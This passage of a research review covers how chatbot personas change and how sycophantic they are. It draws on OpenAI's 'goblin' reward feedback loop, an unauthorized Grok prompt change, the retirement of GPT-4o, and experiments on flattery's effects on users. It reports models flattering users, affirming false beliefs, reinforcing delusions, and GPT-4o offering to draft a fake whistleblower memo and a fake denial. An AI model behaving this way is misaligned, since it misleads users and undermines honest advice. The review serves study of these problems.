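OpenAI's most detailed account of how a persona changes, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), describes a harmless verbal habit in which its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Staff found this while investigating complaints that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. The increases did not seem alarming, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

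This time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", a preset personality whose system prompt called for a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The word was therefore nearly 80 times as common per response with the preset as without it.

The system prompt explained only part of the difference. OpenAI's staff also compared answers the model had given to the same tasks during training, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but they often appeared in the playful answers that the signal scored highly.

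OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. If the rate doubled in Nerdy answers, for instance, it nearly doubled in other answers too, although from a much lower starting point. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
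2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The habit appears more often in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for the model to imitate.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the habit.

OpenAI's comparisons are good evidence that the reward favoured goblins and that the habit spread beyond the preset. The evidence that reused answers then reinforced the habit is less direct. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, along with other overused animals such as raccoons and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Training on reused answers could explain the increase, but OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without those examples.

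OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Staff had taken months to trace the habit to its cause, although anyone could find the habit itself by searching for a single word. GPT-5.5 had started training by then, so they also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

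A reward for a friendly preset could, in principle, make the default persona more agreeable in the same way. No particular word marks agreement, so it would be much harder to count. Users who had never chosen the friendly preset would also have no reason to suspect it had affected their answers.

### Changed instructions in Grok

xAI traced its incidents to changed system prompts. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for those answers, according to a statement from xAI quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when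 a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

xAI reversed the change and said that it had violated the company's policies. Its statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), said that someone had bypassed its normal review of prompt changes. IT-Online reports that xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could inspect them.

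xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. When The Decoder reported this, xAI had not said whether the change of 14 May was responsible.

The May incident is strong evidence that one instruction can change what a chatbot tells a large audience within hours. The political remarks were easy to spot because Grok made them in public and often in reply to unrelated questions. An instruction that affected only private conversations about South African politics would have been much harder to notice. The incident shows little about persuasion, because xAI didn't say in its statement whether anyone believed the claims.

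### The replacement of GPT-4o

In April 2025 users complained that OpenAI had made GPT-4o worse. On 7 August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people posted petitions and protests within hours, according to Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Many used the hashtag #Keep4o.

OpenAI gave in within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but it brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

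Even subscribers who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users attached to the old persona may have wanted it most in those conversations.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be about 900,000 people if that was a share of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The figure doesn't measure how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been free.

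Besides bringing back GPT-4o for a few months, the protests by a fairly small group of users may have influenced the persona that everyone else got. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), about four months after its launch.

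Some protesters described GPT-4o's successors as cold, robotic and soulless, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) did find a difference in sycophancy. In tests through ChatGPT's ordinary interface, GPT-5 flattered less and pushed back more than GPT-4o, although it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Some people who missed GPT-4o's warmth may partly have missed how readily it agreed with them.

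### What users wrote about the changes

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts, published between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One user gave the persona a name and wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others objected mainly to having no choice. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest.

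Wu studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% cited the style or quality of its answers, and 29% cited users' rights. A post could count toward two categories. Only 2% of the classifiable posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

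These studies explain why committed protesters objected, but they can't show how common such feelings were. The accounts in Wu's collection posted about ten times each on average, and there was only about one account for every 140,000 people who used ChatGPT weekly in February 2026. But most people who miss an old persona probably never post about it. Speakers of other languages were upset too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" after the switch.

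*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared attitudes before and after each major model release, using 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. GPT-5 drew the worst reaction of any OpenAI release in the study, with the share of positive posts falling by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative ones rising by 10.3. Users complained about losing a familiar companion, but also about broken routines for writing and coding. Attitudes partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mainly because the complaints about GPT-5 faded.

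People can react badly to a new model for reasons other than its persona. In the same data, negative posts rose even more, by 16 points, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, largely because so many people tried to use it that the service kept failing. Claude 4 had the most favourable reception, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute much of it to a coding tool that became widely available at the same time.

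App reviews are similarly hard to interpret. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, a chatbot app many people use for companionship, to the version available when each review appeared. The average rating typically moved by about 0.3 stars from one version to the next, and the drops were often larger than the rises. The 53,927 negative reviews mostly complained about technical faults, login problems, advertisements, content filters and worse conversations. A smaller number mentioned addiction or mental health. Since a new version can change several parts of the app at once, the ratings can't isolate the effect of a persona change.

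### Persona changes as natural experiments

A natural experiment uses an event that researchers didn't arrange but that splits people into comparable groups, much as a random draw would. Sudden persona changes seem well suited to natural experiments, but no published study appears to have used the April 2025 update or the replacement of GPT-4o to measure changes in people's beliefs or decisions.

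Qiu and colleagues came fairly close by using the dates of model updates in WildChat, but they measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, not what those users believed or did. Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, call the release of GPT-5 a natural experiment and found slightly more negative language after it. But they had only 937 Reddit comments from before the release and 21,474 from after it, and no comparison group. AI models also did much of the research, and some of the data look faulty. For example, the average length recorded for GPT-5's answers was 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o's.

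The most carefully studied example comes from a much smaller service, the AI companion app Replika. In February 2023 it removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority intervened. Companions that had flirted with users now replied, "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The share of posts with words related to mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts).

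To rule out a seasonal pattern, De Freitas and colleagues checked the same weeks in 2022 and found no similar increase in negative posts. A different Replika update had no such effect either. These comparisons make it likely that the persona change caused the distress on Reddit. The posts don't show that mental health problems became five times as common among Replika's users, because upset people may have been more likely to post.

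In a follow-up experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold had an average mourning score of 50.6, compared with 8.5 for those whose companion stayed the same. The score for the cold companion fell to 39.0 when the imagined company let users return to the old version. Random assignment makes the experiment better evidence about cause, but people can't always predict how they would feel.

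A similar study of the April 2025 update would have been harder. Almost everyone got the new version within two days, so there was no obvious comparison group, and the update lasted less than a week. Its effect on the average person might also have been too small for an ordinary survey to detect. Suppose the update shifted an attitude by 0.02 standard deviations, as in the earlier calculation. If researchers had surveyed 5,000 people before the update and another 5,000 during it, the difference between the averages would have had a standard error of 0.02, as large as the effect. They would have needed about 40,000 people in each survey for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level.

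OpenAI was in a better position to run such a study. Its A/B test had already given the new version to some users and not others, and the release and rollback took time, so some people had the flattering version for longer. If the order in which users got and lost that version was unrelated to who they were, OpenAI could have compared these groups. Its usual measures, such as ratings and usage, would not have been enough, so it would have had to ask people what they believed or had decided to do.

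The first difficulty for outside researchers is knowing when a persona has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) looked for changes by asking several chatbots the same political questions every day. It found at least three that lasted several days and coincided with identifiable events. For example, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

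*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found a change in GPT-5 that happened sometime between mid-August and early October 2025. In the paper's October tests, the model's pattern of good and bad behaviour was the reverse of what another team had found in August. Results for GPT-4o were about the same both times, so a difference in testing methods probably doesn't fully explain the reversal.

Developers may never publish an incident report about changes like these. But if daily tests showed when the changes happened, researchers who regularly survey the same people could compare users' answers before and after each change, with users of other chatbots as a comparison group.

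## Experiments on models: whether a change of tone changes the content

A developer that makes its chatbot friendlier may assume that only the wording will change. Researchers can test this without recruiting users, by putting the same questions to two versions of a model that differ in manner and comparing the answers. If the questions have known answers, researchers can check whether the change in tone introduces mistakes. These tests can't show what people do with the answers, but they can cover far more questions than an experiment on people could.

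### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer. One was GPT-4o, and the others were open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned each model, giving it a short extra round of training to imitate the rewritten answers. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

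The researchers tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The originals got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions.

The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points, but the average in the main analysis is 7.4. The average gap exceeded 10 points only when the user's message contained more than the question:

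| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

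Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

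The most informative check trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes.

It is less clear which part of warmth causes the mistakes. The warm style included "validating language", so the training may have taught the models some sycophancy directly. But the models also made more mistakes when the user had expressed no belief to validate, so a habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation.

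### Whether the result applies to large developers

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models only by having them imitate warm answers, with no penalty for mistakes. Large developers don't normally train models this way. OpenAI, for example, also scores answers for correctness.

The earlier example with invented scores shows why this could matter. If the model produces only the frank answer and the flattering one, training favours flattery once user approval has more than about 29% of the weight. If it also produces a warm, accurate answer that scores 0.8 for both accuracy and approval, training favours flattery only when approval has more than two thirds of the weight.

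Models can write replies that are warm in tone but still tell readers they were in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such AI-written replies in an experiment on people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether either method removes the extra errors.

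Scoring answers for correctness does not guarantee accuracy, as OpenAI's faulty update of April 2025 showed. A large developer can probably avoid much of the loss of accuracy, but only if it measures accuracy in conversations where users are sad or mistaken. Standard knowledge tests would have missed most of the problem.

The result applies more directly to smaller companies that build companion apps by fine-tuning an existing model. It may also apply to preset personalities, which a developer can create with a system prompt alone. When Ibrahim and colleagues only instructed three of the models to be warm, the effect was smaller and less consistent, but if the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in the Qwen model and 12 in the larger Llama model.

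### How often ordinary models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models as their developers had released them, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They used 11,587 prompts of three kinds:

- **Requests for advice.** Each of these 3,027 questions came with a human answer, nearly always a top-rated reply from the discussion site Reddit. A few came from professional advice columnists.
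- **Disputes.** In 2,000 Reddit posts, people described a conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the top-rated comment said they had.
- **Questionable actions.** These 6,560 statements described actions such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document.

In one dispute, a visitor to a park with no bins left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The top comment said that the park expected visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

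The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points, not a 49% increase. For requests for advice, the article compares each model with a human rate of 39% and reports an average difference of 48 points. An earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the underlying counts. Among answers that took a clear position, the models affirmed the user's action 77% to 94% of the time, with an average of 87%. The models were therefore more than twice as likely as people to affirm it.

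However, most answers didn't take a clear position. The researchers left out 57% to 86% of each model's answers to the requests for advice, and 68% of the human ones, because they were neutral or only implied approval. Counting every answer gives a different picture:

| Answers to requests for advice | Models, on average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly affirmed the action | 25% | 12% |
| Clearly did not affirm it | 3% | 19% |
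| Neutral or only implied approval | 72% | 68% |

The gap in affirmation shrinks from 48 points to about 13, although the models still affirm about twice as often as people do. The difference in disapproval is more striking, since people clearly withheld approval about six times as often as the models did.

The human answers may also be harsher than the advice most people get, because Reddit users can be blunt with strangers. A comparison with advice from friends, who might have been gentler, could show a smaller gap.

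In the disputes, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had selected posts where the top comment blamed the writer. Random guessing would have given 50%, so this result alone doesn't distinguish sycophancy from poor judgement. When the models could answer freely instead of choosing one of two verdicts, they sided with the user in 56% of cases.

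The models affirmed the questionable actions at an average rate of 47%, with individual rates ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's. GPT-5 affirmed the action in 57% of its clear answers, but only 8% of its answers were clear.

### Why different tests give different rates

GPT-4.1 Mini's measured rate of sycophancy depends heavily on how researchers define it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the writer. It counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong, and found that 73% of answers were. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only cases where a model abandoned its own opinion to match the user's preference, and found a rate of 6.7%.

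Jiang and colleagues first asked each model 30 times whether something was good or bad, and kept the topic only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. They then began a new conversation in which the user expressed the opposite preference but gave no reasons. If the model took the user's side, they counted the answer as sycophantic. Across 17 models, the share of sycophantic answers ranged from 5% to 56%, and more capable models tended to have lower rates.

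The test misses some sycophancy, because a model can flatter someone without changing its answer. The test can also count reasonable behaviour as sycophancy. If someone asks whether evening classes are a good idea and says they would enjoy them, that preference is relevant to the answer. This may help explain why models reversed 39% of their answers about education but only 7% of those about the environment.

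| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming a false belief | Warm models about 40% more likely to do it |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming the user's action, among answers with a clear position | 77% to 94% on requests for advice |
| Jain and colleagues | Suggesting no fault when Reddit users blamed the writer | 30% to 73% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reversing an opinion to match the user's preference | 5% to 56% |
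| Conlon and Schwardmann | Giving more arguments for the user's leaning than against it | All 102 models, on average |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | Overt praise or flattery in each reply | Nearly once per reply for GPT-5 in ChatGPT |

These rates can't be averaged or ranked against one another. A developer could also improve on one measure without improving on the rest. For example, a model trained to stand by its opinions might still choose mostly arguments that the user would like. The choice of arguments may matter more than compliments. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their measures, the balance of arguments best predicted how advice changed people's decisions, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

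The grading is another source of error, since Ibrahim, Cheng, Jain and their colleagues all used GPT-4o as a grader and their results could share its mistakes. They checked samples against human judgements and found reasonable agreement, but people also disagree about the subtler cases. Cheng and colleagues' two human graders agreed on 84% of answers when choosing between affirming and not affirming. When they could also choose implied approval or neutrality, they agreed on only 49%.

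Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise, from a single answer, whether a model had reversed its opinion to suit the user. Given one sycophantic answer and one that wasn't, the best version would pick out the sycophantic one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had removed some obvious clues by telling the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of the answer, but someone who sees only one answer may still have trouble working out how much to discount it.

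### What memory and context add

Most of these tests begin with a blank conversation, but a regular user's chatbot may have weeks of earlier messages to draw on. Jain and colleagues asked 38 US college students to use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models the same ten disputes with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile they had distilled from it.

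| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate rose from 30% to roughly 75%. The profile was much shorter than the full history, so the amount of information about the user can't explain the difference. When the researchers supplied a profile, they also instructed the models to personalise their answers, and this instruction may have caused much of the increase.

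When the researchers replaced the student's history with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. A long conversation might therefore make some models more agreeable even if the user reveals nothing personal.

Jain and colleagues also asked two models to explain policies on ten political topics, and had the students rate how closely the explanations matched their own views. Giving the models a student's history made no significant difference on average. But the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when the model could accurately infer the student's politics. Two people using a model with the same default persona may therefore get different accounts of the same issue.

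The researchers built the memory profiles themselves, and commercial memory features may work differently. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that memory doesn't have to increase sycophancy. A developer would need to test its own product with memory switched on, because a test without it could miss most of the flattery that regular users receive.

### The consumer product and the developer interface

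All the experiments so far in this section tested models outside the apps that consumers use. Researchers usually reach a commercial model through the developer interface, which lets software send it thousands of messages. The consumer app may add its own system prompt and safety filters, or pass a sensitive conversation to another model.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two routes for GPT-4o and GPT-5, using versions that OpenAI offered to developers as matches for the models in ChatGPT. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, another AI model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or grand scientific ideas. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

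GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5, however, behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT. Because the difference was reversed between the two models, researchers can't apply one standard correction to results from the developer interface.

Even in ChatGPT, GPT-4o could make matters worse. In a conversation about vaccines, it offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, then suggested adding a fake official denial.

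In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so less often at first and more often as the conversation went on. A test of only the first few replies would have made GPT-4o look more careful, although someone whose delusion is deepening needs help most later on.

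With only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, the exact ratios are uncertain. The graders' scores for individual behaviours were only moderately correlated, at 0.41. The ChatGPT tests also used temporary chats without memory, so they don't fully represent a regular user's experience. But a 40-fold difference is so large that results from the developer interface are weak evidence about what ChatGPT's users see.

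### Whether models are becoming more sycophantic

If users reward flattery, competition might make each generation of models more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend in 102 models from 17 companies, including several released in 2026. They wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, one from a user leaning each way. Another AI model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply.

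Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. The earliest few were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year). The other two measures, agreement and flattery, showed no significant trend either.

This is good evidence against a steady, industry-wide rise in one-sided first replies. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that more capable models reverse their opinions less often. Newer models could hold their opinions more firmly and still present mostly the arguments that suit the user.

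The comparison can't rule out that sycophancy has risen for regular users, because each model received only a single message, with no memory or earlier conversation. If more users turned on memory features that encouraged flattery, their chatbots could become more sycophantic even if the models' replies under these test conditions stayed the same.

The comparison also gives each model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. A change in ChatGPT's default persona could affect more people than changes in dozens of smaller models but would barely move the average. A problem that lasted only a few days, like the one in April 2025, might not appear in the data.

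## Experiments on people: one conversation with a flattering assistant

Flattering answers matter to society only if they change what people think or do. Most randomised experiments that test whether they do measure the effects immediately after a single short conversation, so they can't show how long the effects last.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They preregistered all three, which means they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

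In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had blamed the writer of each post, while GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read one reply, which either endorsed their imagined actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them.

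Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how the ratings differed between those who got flattery and those who got criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with friendly or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
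| Imagined quarrel, with a reply supposedly from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments. People know far more about their own arguments than about a stranger's, and many have already made up their minds. Even so, a difference of one point on a seven-point scale is large for a single conversation.

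Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person. Among those who got criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattery. Writing a letter for an experiment is easier than apologising in person, but it is closer to real behaviour than a rating.

Friendly wording made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The endorsement caused the harm, whether or not the wording was warm. This supports treating warmth and sycophancy as separate features.

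Knowing that the advice came from an AI didn't protect people either. Participants trusted a reply more when they believed a person had written it, but flattery influenced their judgement about as much in both cases. Flattery had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser objective. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair", perhaps because they couldn't see what the replies left out.

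The experiments compared flattery only with criticism. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, the published percentages imply that people's average rating of how right they were was about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after flattery. Without knowing how people would have answered with no conversation, we can't tell how much flattery raised the rating and how much criticism lowered it.

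A later experiment suggests that the criticism mattered. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people considering conflicts. Cheng and Lee, who worked on the quarrel experiments, also worked on this one. After one conversation, the flattered participants blamed the other person no more than the rest did and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. But the experiment measured blame, and people can decline to apologise without blaming anyone more than before.

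### Political attitudes

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test whether flattery also hardens political opinions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the standard model, another with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

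Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The standard model, which had no instructions about whether to agree, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

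That result is somewhat reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but with about 270 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Conlon and Schwardmann reviewed the work and also concluded that standard models had no effect.

The last experiment tested which part of flattery changes attitudes. Some of its 1,183 participants talked to chatbots that used facts to support or oppose their views, and others to chatbots that merely validated them or disagreed. People who heard agreement ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who heard disagreement, but only when the chatbots used facts. Validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations.

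This matches Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the balance of arguments predicted the effects on decisions better than compliments did. It also means that users may have trouble noticing what is influencing them. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. The validating chatbots also made participants more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

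Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found less movement in a smaller experiment. They had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media with one of four personas built on GPT-5.4-mini:

- The baseline persona had no added instructions about its manner.
- The "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement, but had instructions to remain respectful.
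- The "soft" sycophantic persona was supportive and disagreed only gently.
- The "hard" sycophantic persona agreed with users even at the expense of accuracy.

People changed their rating of an issue in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between the personas. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline persona. Each persona had about 50 participants, so the experiment could have detected only fairly large differences in how often opinions changed.

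### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann wanted to know whether flattery distorts decisions in general. They took 30 tasks from earlier research so that they couldn't choose tasks to suit a particular result. In one task, participants had $3 and decided how much of it to send to a stranger, who would receive double that amount but had a 10% chance of receiving nothing. Other tasks included estimating a tax bill, investing money, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. In most of the tasks, real money depended on the answer.

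About 1,500 US adults did ten tasks each. In each task, they first said which way they were leaning, such as toward sending the stranger a small or a substantial amount. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided without a chatbot. In the rest, they talked to one of two chatbots for about three minutes before deciding. One was a baseline designed to resemble ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Both ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

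The baseline chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. People with opposite leanings still moved toward each other, by about a tenth of a standard deviation on each side, though they should have moved apart if they had taken the arguments at face value. The gap between the two sides was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot and 0.22 smaller after a three-minute conversation with the baseline chatbot, a reduction of roughly a fifth.

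The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, although only 10 of those results were at least marginally significant on their own. One task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant divergence. The researchers found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with a correct answer and matters of preference.

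Convergence isn't always an improvement, because people who want different things should often make different choices. In the tasks with a correct answer, participants' accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that they learned something. Matters of preference have no correct answer to check against. Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but flattery could also produce that confidence.

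Chatbots might also bring answers closer together by confusing people, since random errors tend to pull extreme answers toward the middle. Conlon and Schwardmann found some sign of this in the three yes-or-no tasks but little in the others, and confusion wouldn't explain the gain in accuracy. Extra time to think doesn't seem to explain the convergence either, because answers didn't converge more after longer conversations, though they did after conversations with more objective facts. These comparisons are only correlations, since the researchers didn't randomly assign the length or content of the conversations.

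The more flattering chatbot largely removed the convergence but did not push people apart. It raised the share of arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%. Participants with opposite leanings ended up only 0.03 standard deviations closer than without a chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. This chatbot was more sycophantic than any of the 102 commercial and open models the researchers later tested.

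Few experts predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science. 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive choices apart, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as the actual effect or larger. The survey had asked about sycophancy first, which may have made the experts more pessimistic. Judging by their answers, most of those who did predict convergence expected flattery to backfire, so that more of it would bring people closer together, but the extra flattery did the opposite.

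### Why the results differ

These experiments tested different amounts of flattery and compared it with different alternatives.

| Experiment | Flattering chatbot | Alternative | Effect of the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Endorsed users about as often as leading models do | Critical chatbot | People felt 1.04 points more in the right |
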